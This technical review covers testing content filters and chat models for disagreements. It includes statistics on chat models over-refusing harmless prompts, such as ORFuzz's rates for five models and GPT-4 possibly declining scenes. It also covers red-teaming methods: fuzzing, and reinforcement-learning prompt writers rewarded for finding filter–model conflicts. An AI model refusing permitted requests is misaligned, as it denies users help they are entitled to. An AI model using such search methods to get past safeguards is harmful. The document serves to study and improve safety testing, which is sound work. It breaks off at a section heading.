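An older study, *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024), measured how often OpenAI's filter flags text written by OpenAI's own chat models. The researchers took plot summaries from the first seasons of 100 popular US television shows and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a script from each. They sent the scripts to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which developers use to check text for harmful content. The endpoint flagged 18.6% of the 6,618 scripts by GPT-3.5 and 17.2% of the 3,309 by GPT-4.

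The endpoint also flagged 69% of 81 real scripts from the same shows, including half of those from shows rated TV-PG, a rating that means parents may want to watch with younger children. Violence was a common reason for a flag. Crime, fantasy and animated shows were more likely than others to trigger one. The higher rate for real scripts is hard to interpret because they are usually much longer than a script GPT-3.5 could write in a single reply, and a longer text has more content that could trigger a flag.

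Flagged text wasn't always blocked, either. In ChatGPT at the time, some flagged text stayed visible with an orange warning, and other text disappeared behind a red notice. Developers who used the models through OpenAI's API received the script either way. So the study shows how often the filter flagged the chat model's writing, but not how often ChatGPT hid a script from the user.

The models and the endpoint date from late 2023, so the rates are historical. Fasching and Lelkes tested a later OpenAI filter, but on hate speech rather than fiction. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) builds on the television study and examines how filters treat text about particular identities. It also cites evidence from the television study that GPT-4 may have moderated some of its own writing. If so, GPT-4's slightly lower flag rate may reflect scenes it declined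 to write, which the filter never checked, rather than greater agreement with the filter.

None of these studies gives the kind of disagreement rate that a two-by-two count would. Mahomed and colleagues counted the model outputs that the filter flagged, and Li and Zhan counted blocked replies that were safe. Rao and colleagues' figures show how many extra requests a filter rejects, but not how many both the filter and the chat model reject.

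### Tests that leave out refused requests

Some test sets for filters contain only requests that a chat model answered, so a filter's score on them doesn't measure how it handles requests the model refused. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test set of more than 100,000 items, has this limit in its finance and law conversations. The team drew rules from published policies, such as guidance from financial regulators and bar associations, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write requests that either broke or respected each rule. They then collected o4-mini's replies and kept only the conversations in which it had not refused.

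Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 forbidden requests, and the chat model refuses 900 of them:

| | Model refuses | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 880 | 50 | 930 |
| Filter allows | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The filter catches 93% of all 1,000 requests, but if the tester keeps only the 100 that the chat model answered, the same filter catches 50%. The rate drops because requests that are hard for one component to recognise as harmful are often hard for the other.

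The lower figure is the useful one for a developer who plans to run this filter with this chat model, because it shows how often the filter will stop a harmful answer that the model would give. The higher figure can mislead, because a developer who knew only that the filter misses 7% of forbidden requests and the model answers 10% might multiply the two and expect 0.7% to get past both. In the table, 50 of the 1,000 requests get past both, which is 5%, or about seven times as many.

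The 50% figure applies only to this chat model, since a different model would answer a different set of requests. It also excludes the 20 requests that the model refuses and the filter allows. Those are disagreements too, and they would lead to harmful answers if a later version of the model stopped refusing them.

The selection affects permitted requests in a similar way. If o4-mini wrongly refused a harmless question about tax law, the question dropped out of the conversation set. Every false alarm a filter raises on the remaining questions is therefore a case where the user would otherwise have received an answer, and the test can't detect harmless questions that both components would reject.

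Kang and colleagues also tested filters on the finance and law requests without replies, including the requests that o4-mini refused. Comparing a filter's score on these requests with its score on the conversations wouldn't isolate the effect of removing refused requests, because the filter can also read the replies in the conversations, which may make harmful exchanges easier to recognise. A tester could separate the two effects by giving the filter the requests without replies, first all of them and then only the ones the model answered.

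### Subjects that divide them

Some large disagreements arise because one filter barely covers a subject. Kang and colleagues tested 19 filters in eight fields. These are the shares of unsafe items that five of them caught in four of the fields:

| Filter | Messaging on social media | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 81.6% | 86.0% | 74.3% | 90.0% |
| WildGuard | 85.1% | 77.1% | 63.8% | 86.2% |
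| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 65.8% | 75.9% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 14.7% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 46.9% |
| Azure Content Safety | 12.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The gap between two filters' catch rates is the minimum rate at which they disagree. Granite Guardian caught 86% of the unsafe finance items and Microsoft's Azure filter caught none, so they disagreed on 86% of them. Granite Guardian and WildGuard disagreed on at least 8.9% of those items, and possibly on many more, since each may have caught items the other missed.

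The 86-point gap probably reflects the filters' different purposes. The finance items cover topics such as insider trading and money laundering, which a filter for violence or sexual content isn't designed to block. A developer who needs rules on insider trading should choose a filter that covers it or rely on the chat model. Testing thousands more prompts on insider trading would only confirm that a filter for violence or sexual content doesn't cover it.

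The filters in this study also missed many unsafe items within subjects that most of them cover. On social media, the 19 filters caught an average of 47.9% of the unsafe items, whereas Li and Zhan found overblocking. The test sets explain at least part of this difference. Kang and colleagues' unsafe items break specific written rules, sometimes subtly, while XSTest consists of harmless prompts that sound alarming. A tester who used only one of these sets could conclude that filters in general are too lax or too strict, depending on the set.

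Where filters do cover the same subject, disagreements recur over sexual content, slurs, politics, practical information about health or risky activities, and, at least for the older OpenAI models, violent fiction. Testers could sensibly start with prompts on these subjects. A harmless sentence can contain words associated with harm, and the wart example shows that three filters may disagree about what counts as harmful.

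Text about particular groups of people needs separate attention because filters can agree on it by making the same mistake. In Stranisci and colleagues' sample of sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged, Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of those that mention transgender people and 43.6% of those that mention cisgender people. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% and 21.5%, respectively, and the gap was similar for MD-Judge. All three also flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men.

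Those gaps don't prove that the filters react to the identity itself, since web pages about different groups differ in other ways. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mention Central America, but it may have been reacting to sexual content rather than to the region, since the list of sexual terms also flagged 99.3% of those sentences. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to change only the group that a sentence names, as Fasching and Lelkes did with their templates.

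## How can known prompts be varied to expose conflicts?

Most searches for conflicts start from existing prompts, such as those in a public test set or a log of users' questions. A tester can run these prompts unchanged, or edit them and see whether either component's verdict changes. A prompt used as a starting point is called a seed, and the seed in this section is the paracetamol question.

### Running the same prompts through both components

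Differential testing grew out of work on compilers at the computer company Digital in the 1990s. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) reports that his team's randomly generated C programs exposed new bugs every day, mostly in the compilers the team used for comparison.

The team put much of its work into the test programs. Random characters exercised little more than the first stage of a compiler, so the team moved up through seven levels of input quality, ending with valid programs that resembled real ones. Someone testing a filter and a chat model faces a similar problem, because random strings would reveal almost nothing about safety and most ordinary traffic is too easy to expose conflicts. The useful prompts are realistic ones close to the limits of the policy.

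McKeeman's team also shortened every program that exposed a difference, starting from originals of 500 or 600 lines. A script tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement, and kept each change that preserved the difference, until only a few lines remained. This could take 10,000 compilations or more, but it saved a person from reading the original. A tester can shorten a long message about a toothache, a night shift and a packet of paracetamol in the same way, deleting sentences as long as the filter and chat model still disagree. If they start to agree when the words "signs of an overdose" are deleted, the reviewer can start by examining that phrase.

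Random testing finds the same bug repeatedly until someone fixes it, so disagreements can far outnumber faults. McKeeman reports that developers with a backlog of customer complaints didn't welcome more bug reports from a machine.

*Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes how engineers at Google run the same input through two versions of a program. Any unintended difference between the results is suspect. A filter and a chat model are separate programs trained for different jobs, so more of the differences between them will be legitimate.

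A fixed set of prompts also exposes only the conflicts that those exact prompts trigger. If both components accept the paracetamol question, the test goes on to the next prompt, even though the components might disagree about a slightly different wording.

### Pushing two systems apart

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) began with inputs on which several neural networks agreed and altered them until one network gave a different answer. They tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, including recognising objects in photographs, steering a car and detecting malicious software. None processed ordinary language.

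The search takes an input *x* that all three networks assign to the same class *c*. It picks one network, *j*, at random and changes *x* to increase this total:

Σₖ≠ⱼ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ *f*ₙ(*x*)

*F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* gives to class *c*. The sum at the start rewards changes that keep the other networks at their original answer, and the term with λ₁ rewards changes that move network *j* away from it. The last term rewards activating a neuron *n* that earlier tests left inactive. The two λs set the relative weights of these terms. The program calculates how each small change to the input would affect the total, makes the changes that raise it, and repeats until the networks disagree.

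Pei and colleagues restricted the changes to keep the altered inputs realistic. For photographs, one rule allowed the program only to brighten or darken the whole picture. In one road scene, a steering network handled the original picture correctly but steered the car into a guardrail when the program darkened the picture slightly.

With 2,000 seeds for each network, the search found between 789 and 2,000 differences per network. Many of these can share a cause, as with compilers. In one run on handwritten digits, adding the neuron term reduced the differences from 871 to 776 but made the altered images more varied. Pei and colleagues preferred the smaller, more varied collection.

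A tester can use the same search plan on a filter and a chat model: start with an input they agree on, try to change one verdict while keeping the other the same, and keep the input realistic. The calculation mostly doesn't carry over, though. A program can make a pixel slightly darker, but it can't make the word "paracetamol" slightly different, so it has to try whole edits and check the results. A hosted filter also usually returns a score without the internal values needed to calculate the effect of each change. Pei and colleagues labelled their new inputs with the majority answer of the three networks, which a tester can't do with one filter and one chat model.

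### Edits that should not change the verdict

Metamorphic testing compares a system's verdict on an input with its verdict on an edited version of that input. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey, Barr, Harman and colleagues list it among the ways to automate a test oracle. The tester states a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the two results should be related. In the simplest kind, an edit *T* should leave the verdict *V* unchanged:

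*V*(*T*(*x*)) = *V*(*x*)

Four common edits are paraphrase, translation, a change of spelling, and swapping one identity term for another. The verdicts below are invented, to show how a test might turn out when a worried spouse asks the paracetamol question:

| Edit | Wording | Filter | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | How much paracetamol can my husband safely take in a day, and what are the signs of an overdose? | Allows | Answers |
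| Paraphrase | What is my husband's daily limit for paracetamol, and how would I know if he had overdosed? | Blocks | Answers |
| Translation | The original question in German | Allows | Answers |
| Spelling | "Paracetmol" instead of "paracetamol" | Allows | Answers |
| Identity term | "My wife" instead of "my husband" | Allows | Refuses |

The paraphrase creates a conflict where there was none, and it gives the tester more information than a plain comparison would. The filter has allowed and blocked the same question, so the tester knows without consulting the policy that at least one of its verdicts is wrong. The chat model has been consistent but may still be wrong, since a model that answered every request would also be consistent. If a paraphrase had changed both verdicts, the disagreement rate would have stayed the same, but both components would have broken the relation.

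A chat model can respond differently to the same prompt from one run to the next, so the refusal in the last row is weak evidence until the tester reruns both versions. If the model refuses the husband's version in 2 of 20 runs and the wife's in 9 of 20, that is stronger evidence that the wording caused the difference.

The edit must also preserve every detail that matters under the policy. Changing "my husband" to "my six-year-old" changes the safe dose, and the policy may call for a more cautious reply, so a different verdict could be correct. Translation is safer in principle because it should keep those details the same. But if a component handles German poorly, the test may measure its language skills rather than its safety rules. That weakness still matters if the company offers the product in Germany.

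#### Four moderation services

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, applied two such edits to comments and sent the results to four commercial filters, but did not test a chat model. One edit translated a random sentence into German and back. The other had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the whole comment. The comments came from a public collection about gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation, and from political groups on Reddit.

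They measured the change in the share of comments that each service labelled unsafe. These are the smallest and largest changes across the five sets of comments, in percentage points:

| Service | Translation into German and back | Rewriting by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.74–5.73 | 20.05–31.77 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 2.83–6.43 | 8.82–17.44 |
| Perspective | 1.27–2.63 | 7.28–14.37 |
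| Clarifai | 1.66–2.90 | 5.40–12.81 |

The same rewriting therefore affected the services very differently. On comments about sexual orientation, it changed the share that OpenAI's filter flagged by 31.77 percentage points and the share that Clarifai's flagged by 8.89. The gap between the two shares must have changed by at least 22.88 points, so it was at least half that size either before or after the rewriting. The two filters must therefore have disagreed on at least 11.4% of the comments in either the original or the rewritten version.

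The measure counts only the net shift, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If rewriting 1,000 comments changed 100 verdicts from unsafe to safe and 80 from safe to unsafe, 18% of the verdicts would have changed, but the measure would show 2%. A tester looking for conflicts should count the individual verdicts that change.

Some of the changed verdicts were also correct. Achara and Chhabra read a sample of harmful comments after the rewriting and found that 19 of 200 from the public collection and 16 of 100 from Reddit were no longer harmful. A language model asked to rewrite an insult often produces a more polite version, and a filter that then allows it is correct. Translating a sentence into German and back probably alters the tone less, which may partly explain why it changed fewer verdicts. Before using a rewriting tool for metamorphic testing, a tester should have people check a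 sample of its output for changes in meaning.

In an earlier study, *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) read 2,000 messages from real users in English and Chinese to learn how people alter toxic text. They then defined eleven relations involving characters, words or whole sentences. The filter was supposed to keep flagging each toxic seed after it was edited. Error rates for commercial filters reached 83.9% for Google's, 82.5% for Huawei's and 51% for Baidu's. Retraining an academic model on the edited texts reduced its error rate to between 0% and 5.9% without lowering its accuracy on the original test set. These filters are now several years old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Because every seed was toxic, the method could find missed harm but not harmless text that a filter wrongly blocks.

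### Edits that should change the verdict

A component that allows everything passes every test in which the verdict should stay the same. It fails on minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite correct verdicts. To judge both texts correctly, a component has to recognise the small difference between them.

Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built 163 such pairs to test misogyny filters in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Roman letters. In 72 of the pairs, one sentence uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns the use of that slur. In the other 91, neither sentence contains a slur, but one makes a misogynistic claim and the other a respectful claim about the same topic.

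They scored each classifier by pair consistency:

pair consistency = pairs with both labels correct / all pairs

Requiring both labels in a pair to be correct is stricter than measuring accuracy on individual sentences. For example, a rule that flags every slur labels half of the sentences in the 72 slur pairs correctly, but it gets no pair right because it always gives both sentences the same label.

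Yadav and Bhardwaj tested five simple classifiers. Accuracy on the full set, which also included 90 neutral sentences, ranged from 76.7% to 84.7%. Pair consistency, the share of pairs a classifier got right, ranged from 52.8% to 71.2%. Two classifiers had the same accuracy, 76.7%, but one got 62.6% of the pairs right and the other 52.8%. On the slur pairs alone, even the best classifier got only 81.9% right.

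A large language model was also tested and got everything right, but this is weak evidence of its ability because it had helped write the test and had the test's design in context. The test sentences come from 40 templates, and nobody outside the project checked the labels. The scores can be used to compare classifiers on one skill, but not to predict how often any of them would fail on real comments.

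A tester could make a minimal pair from the paracetamol question by adding a clause in which the person asking admits to planning to poison someone. The policy permits the original and forbids the edited version. A filter that reacts to the word "overdose" may block both, while the chat model answers the original and refuses the edited version, so the two components conflict only on the original. This pattern suggests that the filter ignores the stated purpose. A tester who saw only the original prompt might conclude instead that the filter's threshold is slightly too low.

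The method also finds failures that produce no conflict. If both components reject both versions, they agree with each other but both fail the pair. But the method requires someone to decide the correct verdict for each version, whereas a paraphrase only has to mean the same as the original.

### Fuzzing: repeated edits guided by results

All of these edits come from a list the tester drew up in advance. Fuzzing instead uses the results of earlier edits to choose the next ones. *ORFUZZ* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuzzer that looks for harmless prompts that a chat model refuses. It tests the chat model without a separate filter.

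#### Choosing the seeds

Zhang and colleagues collected more than 300 seeds for each chat model from prompts that had already caused over-refusals. They took these prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench (a larger set), and their own collection of harmless tasks, such as counting the words in an alarming sentence. They sorted the seeds into eight subjects, including crime, cybersecurity, and physical and mental health.

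Published labels weren't a reliable guide to which prompts were harmless. When 20 volunteers rated a sample of OR-Bench prompts labelled harmless, the majority judged about half of them harmful.

To decide which subject and seed to try next, ORFuzz calculates a score for each:

score = *R*/*n* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *R* is the total reward the seed or subject has earned, *n* is how often ORFuzz has tried it, and *t* is the total number of tries. The first term favours options that have earned high average rewards, and the second favours those tried less often. For example, after 50 tries, a crime category with a total reward of 12 from 20 tries would score 0.60 + 0.63 = 1.23. A health category with a total reward of 2.5 from 5 tries would score 0.50 + 1.25 = 1.75, so ORFuzz would choose health despite its lower average reward.

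#### Editing them

ORFuzz edits prompts with ten "mutators", each a written instruction to a language model (DeepSeek-R1). Six make general changes, such as shortening a prompt, rephrasing it or combining it with another. Two introduce alarming words, and two change the setting or the task. For the paracetamol question, one mutator might replace "signs of an overdose" with "signs of poisoning", and another might move the family to a campsite far from the nearest pharmacy.

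The same scoring formula chooses the mutator. DeepSeek-R1 then looks for weaknesses in the mutator's instruction and writes alternatives. ORFuzz tries each version, keeps the one whose prompts earn the highest average reward, and stores notes on what worked. In the experiments, each round applied three versions of an instruction to three seeds, producing nine new prompts. Zhang and colleagues had also tried using reinforcement learning to train a model to write better test prompts, but found the results unsatisfactory.

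#### Judging the replies

The chat model replies to each new prompt, and a judge called OR-Judge estimates two probabilities: that people would consider the prompt harmful, *p*(harmful), and that they would say the reply answers it, *p*(answered). Zhang and colleagues trained OR-Judge on the volunteers' ratings of prompts and replies. The chat model itself supplies a third estimate, *p*(safety), the probability that it refused for safety reasons and not because, say, it lacked information. ORFuzz combines them:

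*p*(refusal) = *p*(safety) × (1 − *p*(answered))

reward = (*p*(refusal) − *p*(harmful) + 1) / 2

If the chat model declines the version about poisoning, the estimates might be 0.9 for safety, 0.2 for answered and 0.1 for harmful. Then *p*(refusal) is 0.72 and the reward is 0.81. If the model instead answers fully and *p*(answered) is 0.95, the reward is about 0.47. A prompt counts as an over-refusal if *p*(harmful) is below 0.5 and *p*(refusal) is above 0.5.

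#### Feeding the results back

ORFuzz adds each reward to the totals for the seed and its subject, and new prompts can become seeds themselves. If the poisoning version earned 0.81, it would make health seeds and the word-replacing mutator more likely choices in later rounds. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 rounds on each of five chat models, which produced 450 prompts per model. They ran three other methods for comparison, and these are the shares of prompts that counted as over-refusals:

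| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Phi 3.5 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORFuzz | 16.00% | 6.44% | 6.44% | 4.67% | 1.33% | 6.98% |
| Rewriting harmful prompts until they seem harmless (OR-Bench's method) | 3.11% | 4.44% | 0.67% | 0.67% | 0.67% | 1.91% |
| GPTFuzz, an earlier fuzzer adapted to the task | 0.44% | 0.44% | 0.67% | 0.89% | 0.44% | 0.58% |
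| Asking DeepSeek-R1 for such prompts | 0.22% | 0.67% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.00% | 0.40% |

ORFuzz found 72 over-refusals in Llama 3.1 (a rate of 16%) and 6 in Phi 3.5 (1.33%). The subjects also varied, with Gemma 2 tending to refuse harmless questions about health and Llama 3.1 harmless questions about crime. A set of prompts tuned to one chat model may therefore reveal little about another.

Guidance clearly helped. When Zhang and colleagues chose seeds at random, the average fell from 6.98% to 4.36%. When they stopped improving the mutators' instructions, it fell to about 3.2% based on the results for individual models, though their text gives 3.82%. ORFuzz's lead over the other methods is harder to interpret because it started from prompts already known to cause over-refusals, while OR-Bench's method started from harmful ones.

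Zhang and colleagues call their 6.98% "validated", but the validation came from OR-Judge, which also supplied the search's rewards, rather than from people reading the new prompts. The search will therefore tend to find prompts that OR-Judge gets wrong, along with real over-refusals. OR-Judge's F1 was 0.97 on whether a reply answered the prompt but only 0.86 on whether the prompt was harmful, so some of the over-refusals are probably reasonable refusals of harmful requests. People could estimate how many by reading a random sample.

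### Changing the fuzzer's target to conflicts

A tester could use the same loop to search for conflicts between a filter and a chat model by changing the reward. This is an adaptation, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. Let *b* be 1 if the filter blocks the prompt and 0 if it allows it, and let *q* be the share of repeated runs in which the chat model refuses. The share of runs in which the verdicts differ is then:

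*d* = |*b* − *q*|

Suppose the filter's threshold is 0.5 and it scores the original paracetamol question 0.4, so *b* is 0. If the chat model refuses the question in one run out of ten, *d* is 0.1. If the version about poisoning scores 0.6 and the model still refuses it in only one run out of ten, *b* becomes 1 and *d* rises to 0.9. ORFuzz would then keep editing that version, although the chat model nearly always answers it and the original reward for it would have been low.

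To stay with harmless prompts, the tester would put *d* in place of *p*(refusal) in the reward and keep the penalty for harmful ones:

reward = (*d* − *p*(harmful) + 1) / 2

With *p*(harmful) at 0.1, the reward rises from 0.5 for the original question to 0.9 for the version about poisoning. The estimate of harm has to come from a judge other than the filter or the chat model. If the filter supplied the estimate, every prompt it wrongly blocked would count as harmful, and the penalty would steer the search away from the conflicts it was meant to find.

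The seed prompts would also change. ORFuzz starts with prompts that the chat model already refuses, but a search for new conflicts would do better to start with prompts on which the components agree, as Pei and colleagues did. Prompts that score just below the filter's threshold are good candidates because a small edit may change the filter's decision. This reward gives no credit for an edit that raises the score from 0.40 to 0.48, even though the edit brings the prompt closer to being blocked, so a small bonus for approaching the threshold would help the search.

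Running each of 450 prompts ten times produces 4,500 replies to classify. Repeating only the prompts on which the first verdicts differ would reduce that number but miss some occasional refusals.

The search would probably also concentrate on whichever kind of conflict is easier to produce. If the filter is stricter than the chat model, most finds will be harmless questions that the filter blocks and the chat model answers, and many will depend on the same few words. Keeping separate reward totals for these conflicts and for prompts that the filter allows but the chat model refuses could help the search find the rarer kind, much as Pei and colleagues' neuron term favoured variety over the number of finds.

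## How can a model be used to search for conflicts?

ORFuzz, the fuzzer in the previous section, uses a language model to edit existing prompts, but a language model can also write test prompts from scratch. A developer can train the model by trial and error, rewarding it whenever a filter and a chat model disagree about a prompt it wrote, or simply ask it for requests that put two rules of a policy in conflict. Both methods can reach subjects that nobody thought to include among the seed prompts. Training adds a risk, because the model will also learn to exploit any mistake in how the tester scores it.

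### A reward for disagreement

Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write prompts on which a chat model and a filter disagree. *Refusal-Aware Red Teaming* is one of the few studies to compare a filter directly with a chat model. The filter, which they call the safety evaluator, gives each prompt a score *s* between 0 and 1 and flags prompts that score above a threshold *τ*. A higher score means the prompt is more likely to be unsafe.

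A refusal probe records the chat model's verdict, returning 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest probe searches the reply for phrases such as "I apologize", which Chen and colleagues call brittle. Such a search can count too many refusals, as one did in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of refusals in cybersecurity work. Training a prompt-writing model with this probe would make the error worse, because the model could earn rewards by asking for a polite letter declining an invitation. The chat model would write "I'm sorry, I can't" in the letter, and the search would record a refusal.

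Chen and colleagues instead read the verdict from the chat model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally. They tried two probes. The first records a refusal when the hidden state lies far enough along a "refusal direction", a direction in the space of those numbers along which refusals tend to lie. The second, a linear classifier, records a refusal when a weighted sum of the numbers is high enough.

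Both probes were trained on harmful instructions from four public test sets and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They may therefore detect whether the model recognises a request as harmful, rather than whether it will refuse. Chen and colleagues cite research finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently. This difference matters most for the borderline prompts that the search is meant to find. For example, a chat model may well recognise overdose as a dangerous subject and still answer the paracetamol question. The refusal-direction probe is also based on the assumption that refusal depends largely on a single direction, which Joad and colleagues dispute.

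#### The refusal gap

The reward for a prompt, which Chen and colleagues call the refusal gap *G*, depends on both verdicts:

- if the model refuses and *s* < *τ*: *G* = *λ*₊ (1 − *s*)
- if the model answers and *s* > *τ*: *G* = *λ*₋ *s*
- if the two agree: *G* = 0

They call the first case over-refusal and the second under-refusal. The factors (1 − *s*) and *s* make the reward larger when the filter's score is further from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a weight of 1, the reward for a refused prompt is 0.9 if the filter scores it 0.1, but 0.55 if the filter scores it 0.45.

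The weights *λ*₊ and *λ*₋ change with every batch of prompts. Each is the size of the batch divided by the number of conflicts of that kind in it. Suppose a batch of 100 prompts contains 5 over-refusals and 20 under-refusals:

| Outcome | Prompts | Weight | Example score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 5 | 100 / 5 = 20 | *s* = 0.1 | 20 × 0.9 = 18 |
| Under-refusal | 20 | 100 / 20 = 5 | *s* = 0.8 | 5 × 0.8 = 4 |
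| Agreement | 75 | – | any | 0 |

A single over-refusal has more weight because over-refusals are rarer, but each kind of conflict has the same total weight, 100. This discourages the prompt writer from producing only the easy kind, which would also be a problem for a fuzzer aimed at conflicts.

Chen and colleagues intend the weights to keep training stable, but small counts could make it unstable. The same prompt would have received 90 instead of 18 if the batch had contained one over-refusal instead of five. With none, the formula would divide by zero, so a tester who copies the method needs a rule for that case and probably a cap on the weights.

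#### When the filter is the one that errs

The terms "over-refusal" and "under-refusal" are accurate only when the filter is right. Suppose someone makes a forbidden request, the filter wrongly scores it 0.1, and the chat model correctly refuses. In the batch above, that prompt would earn 18, the same as a harmless question that the model wrongly refused.

Whether this is a defect depends on the filter's role. If the filter is part of the product, its mistake is a real conflict that the search should find, though calling it "over-refusal" wrongly attributes it to the chat model. If the tester is only using the filter to measure the chat model, the search will report the filter's mistakes as the chat model's, and training will steer the writer towards more of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator can be wrong and suggest using several evaluators or adding human review.

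They used WildGuard as the filter in their main comparison. In their own chart of how well five systems identify refusals, WildGuard did best, with an F1 of 96, and the original Llama Guard did worst, with 80. But the refusal gap depends on how the filter judges prompts, and WildGuard did worse at that task in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

### Training the prompt writer

In each round of training, the prompt writer receives an instruction and writes a prompt, the chat model replies, and the filter scores the prompt. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the writer in small steps to make prompts with high rewards more likely. The filter and the chat model stay the same. Unlike the DeepXplore search, PPO needs only the final reward, so it works with text.

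The full reward has two more parts:

total reward = *G* − *β* × drift + diversity rewards

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures drift, or how far the writer has moved from its starting point, by comparing the probabilities that the trained writer and the original model assign to the same text. If the trained writer is ten times as likely as the original to produce a prompt, that prompt contributes ln 10, or about 2.3, to the measure. With *β* at 0.1, the penalty would be 0.23. Without a penalty, the writer could produce strange strings that confuse the filter but nobody would type. A very large penalty would stop it from learning much.

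Chen and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 8B without the usual restrictions on what it will write, because a model that avoided sensitive subjects would leave them untested. The drift penalty keeps the trained model's prompts close to what the starting model would normally write, which may not resemble what users ask.

#### Rewards for variety

Once a prompt writer finds a question that earns a high reward, it tends to write the same question again with minor changes. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this by adding rewards for prompts that differ from earlier ones, and Chen and colleagues use two of these rewards. One is based on SelfBLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a prompt shares with the others. The other compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. "What is the daily limit for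 paracetamol?" and "How many of these tablets can I take in 24 hours?" share almost no sequences of words, so SelfBLEU would rate them as different, but their embeddings would be similar.

Chen and colleagues add a reward for new topics. A language model estimates how much of a prompt *x* belongs to each topic, which gives a distribution *p*ₓ. The reward is the average difference between that distribution and those of the earlier prompts *X*:

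*B*(*x*) = (1 / |*X*|) Σ JSD(*p*ₓ ‖ *p*ₓ′), summed over every earlier prompt *x*′

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which with base-2 logarithms runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for prompts with no topic in common. If one prompt is entirely about medicine and another is half medicine and half parenting, the divergence is about 0.31. A writer that has covered the paracetamol question thoroughly would get a slightly larger reward for moving to children's medicines, and a much larger one for moving to tax law.

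*DiveR-CT* (2025) addresses the finding that rewards for moving away from past prompts lose their effect as the history grows, because they average over all earlier prompts. After 10,000 prompts, for example, 100 near-copies of a new one change the average by only about 1%, so the writer can keep repeating the new prompt for almost the full reward. Chen and colleagues' topic reward is also an average over past prompts, so it probably has the same weakness. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) still uses the SelfBLEU and embedding terms, but compares each new prompt only with earlier ones that succeeded.

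### Does the trained writer find more conflicts?

Chen and colleagues compared their method with five alternatives. Two used a language model without reinforcement learning, one with examples to imitate and one without. The other three used reinforcement learning, one with no reward for variety, one with a reward for varied replies from the chat model, and one with the earlier curiosity rewards. They report that their method produced the best prompts in quality and variety. The topic reward contributed most to variety, and the refusal-direction probe led to higher peak quality than the linear classifier. They suspect the classifier had overfitted its training data.

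These claims are hard to check. The results appear as curves on charts, and the text gives no figures for the size of the advantage or the number of conflicts found. The main text doesn't name the chat model under test. It also contains no prompts from the search, although one chart is captioned as examples of prompts and replies. A reader can't tell whether the writer found plausible questions or odd strings of text.

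The quality measure is a bigger problem because Chen and colleagues describe it in two different ways. They define it as the intersection-over-union between "target test cases" and all generated test cases, which is the size of the overlap between the two sets divided by the size of the two sets combined. If the target cases are the conflicts, this is the share of generated prompts that produced a conflict, which would be a sensible measure. But the same passage also describes the measure as the concordance between the chat model's refusals and the filter's scores, meaning how well they match.

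Under that second reading, a higher score means fewer conflicts. Suppose the chat model refuses 40 of 100 prompts, the filter flags 50, and 30 are in both groups. The two groups together contain 60 prompts, so the measure is 30/60, or 0.5, and the other 30 prompts are conflicts. If every prompt caused a conflict, no prompt would be in both groups and the measure would be 0. The reported measure therefore supports the abstract's claim of a "substantially higher discovery rate of refusal gaps" only under the first reading.

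The reward uses the filter's score for the prompt, but the description of the quality measure refers to scores for replies, and a prompt and its reply can correctly receive different scores. WildGuard also contributed to both the reward and the assessment of the results, and Chen and colleagues don't report having people check any conflicts.

The reward is still a reasonable basis for a search, since it encourages disagreements in both directions and balances them. A developer who uses this reward should measure success differently, by running the finished prompts again, classifying the chat model's actual replies, and counting the conflicts in which an independent judge finds one of the components at fault.

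### Requests that set two principles against each other

A tester can also plan the prompts instead of training a model to find them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that bring the principles in a model specification into conflict. A model specification is a developer's description of how its models should behave. The team compared chat models with each other and did not set out to test a filter.

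The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three language models write a user request for each pair, in which serving one value would mean giving up some of the other. They then had the models rewrite each request twice, once with the user leaning strongly towards one value and once towards the other. This tripled the number of requests, and more than 410,000 remained after they removed failed attempts.

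For the paracetamol question, the two values might be giving practical health information and caring for people at risk. One rewritten version could come from a nurse who wants the number without warnings, and the other from a student who mentions that a friend has seemed very low. Both are realistic, and a policy that covers only the plain question might not settle how to answer either one.

#### Measuring disagreement between replies

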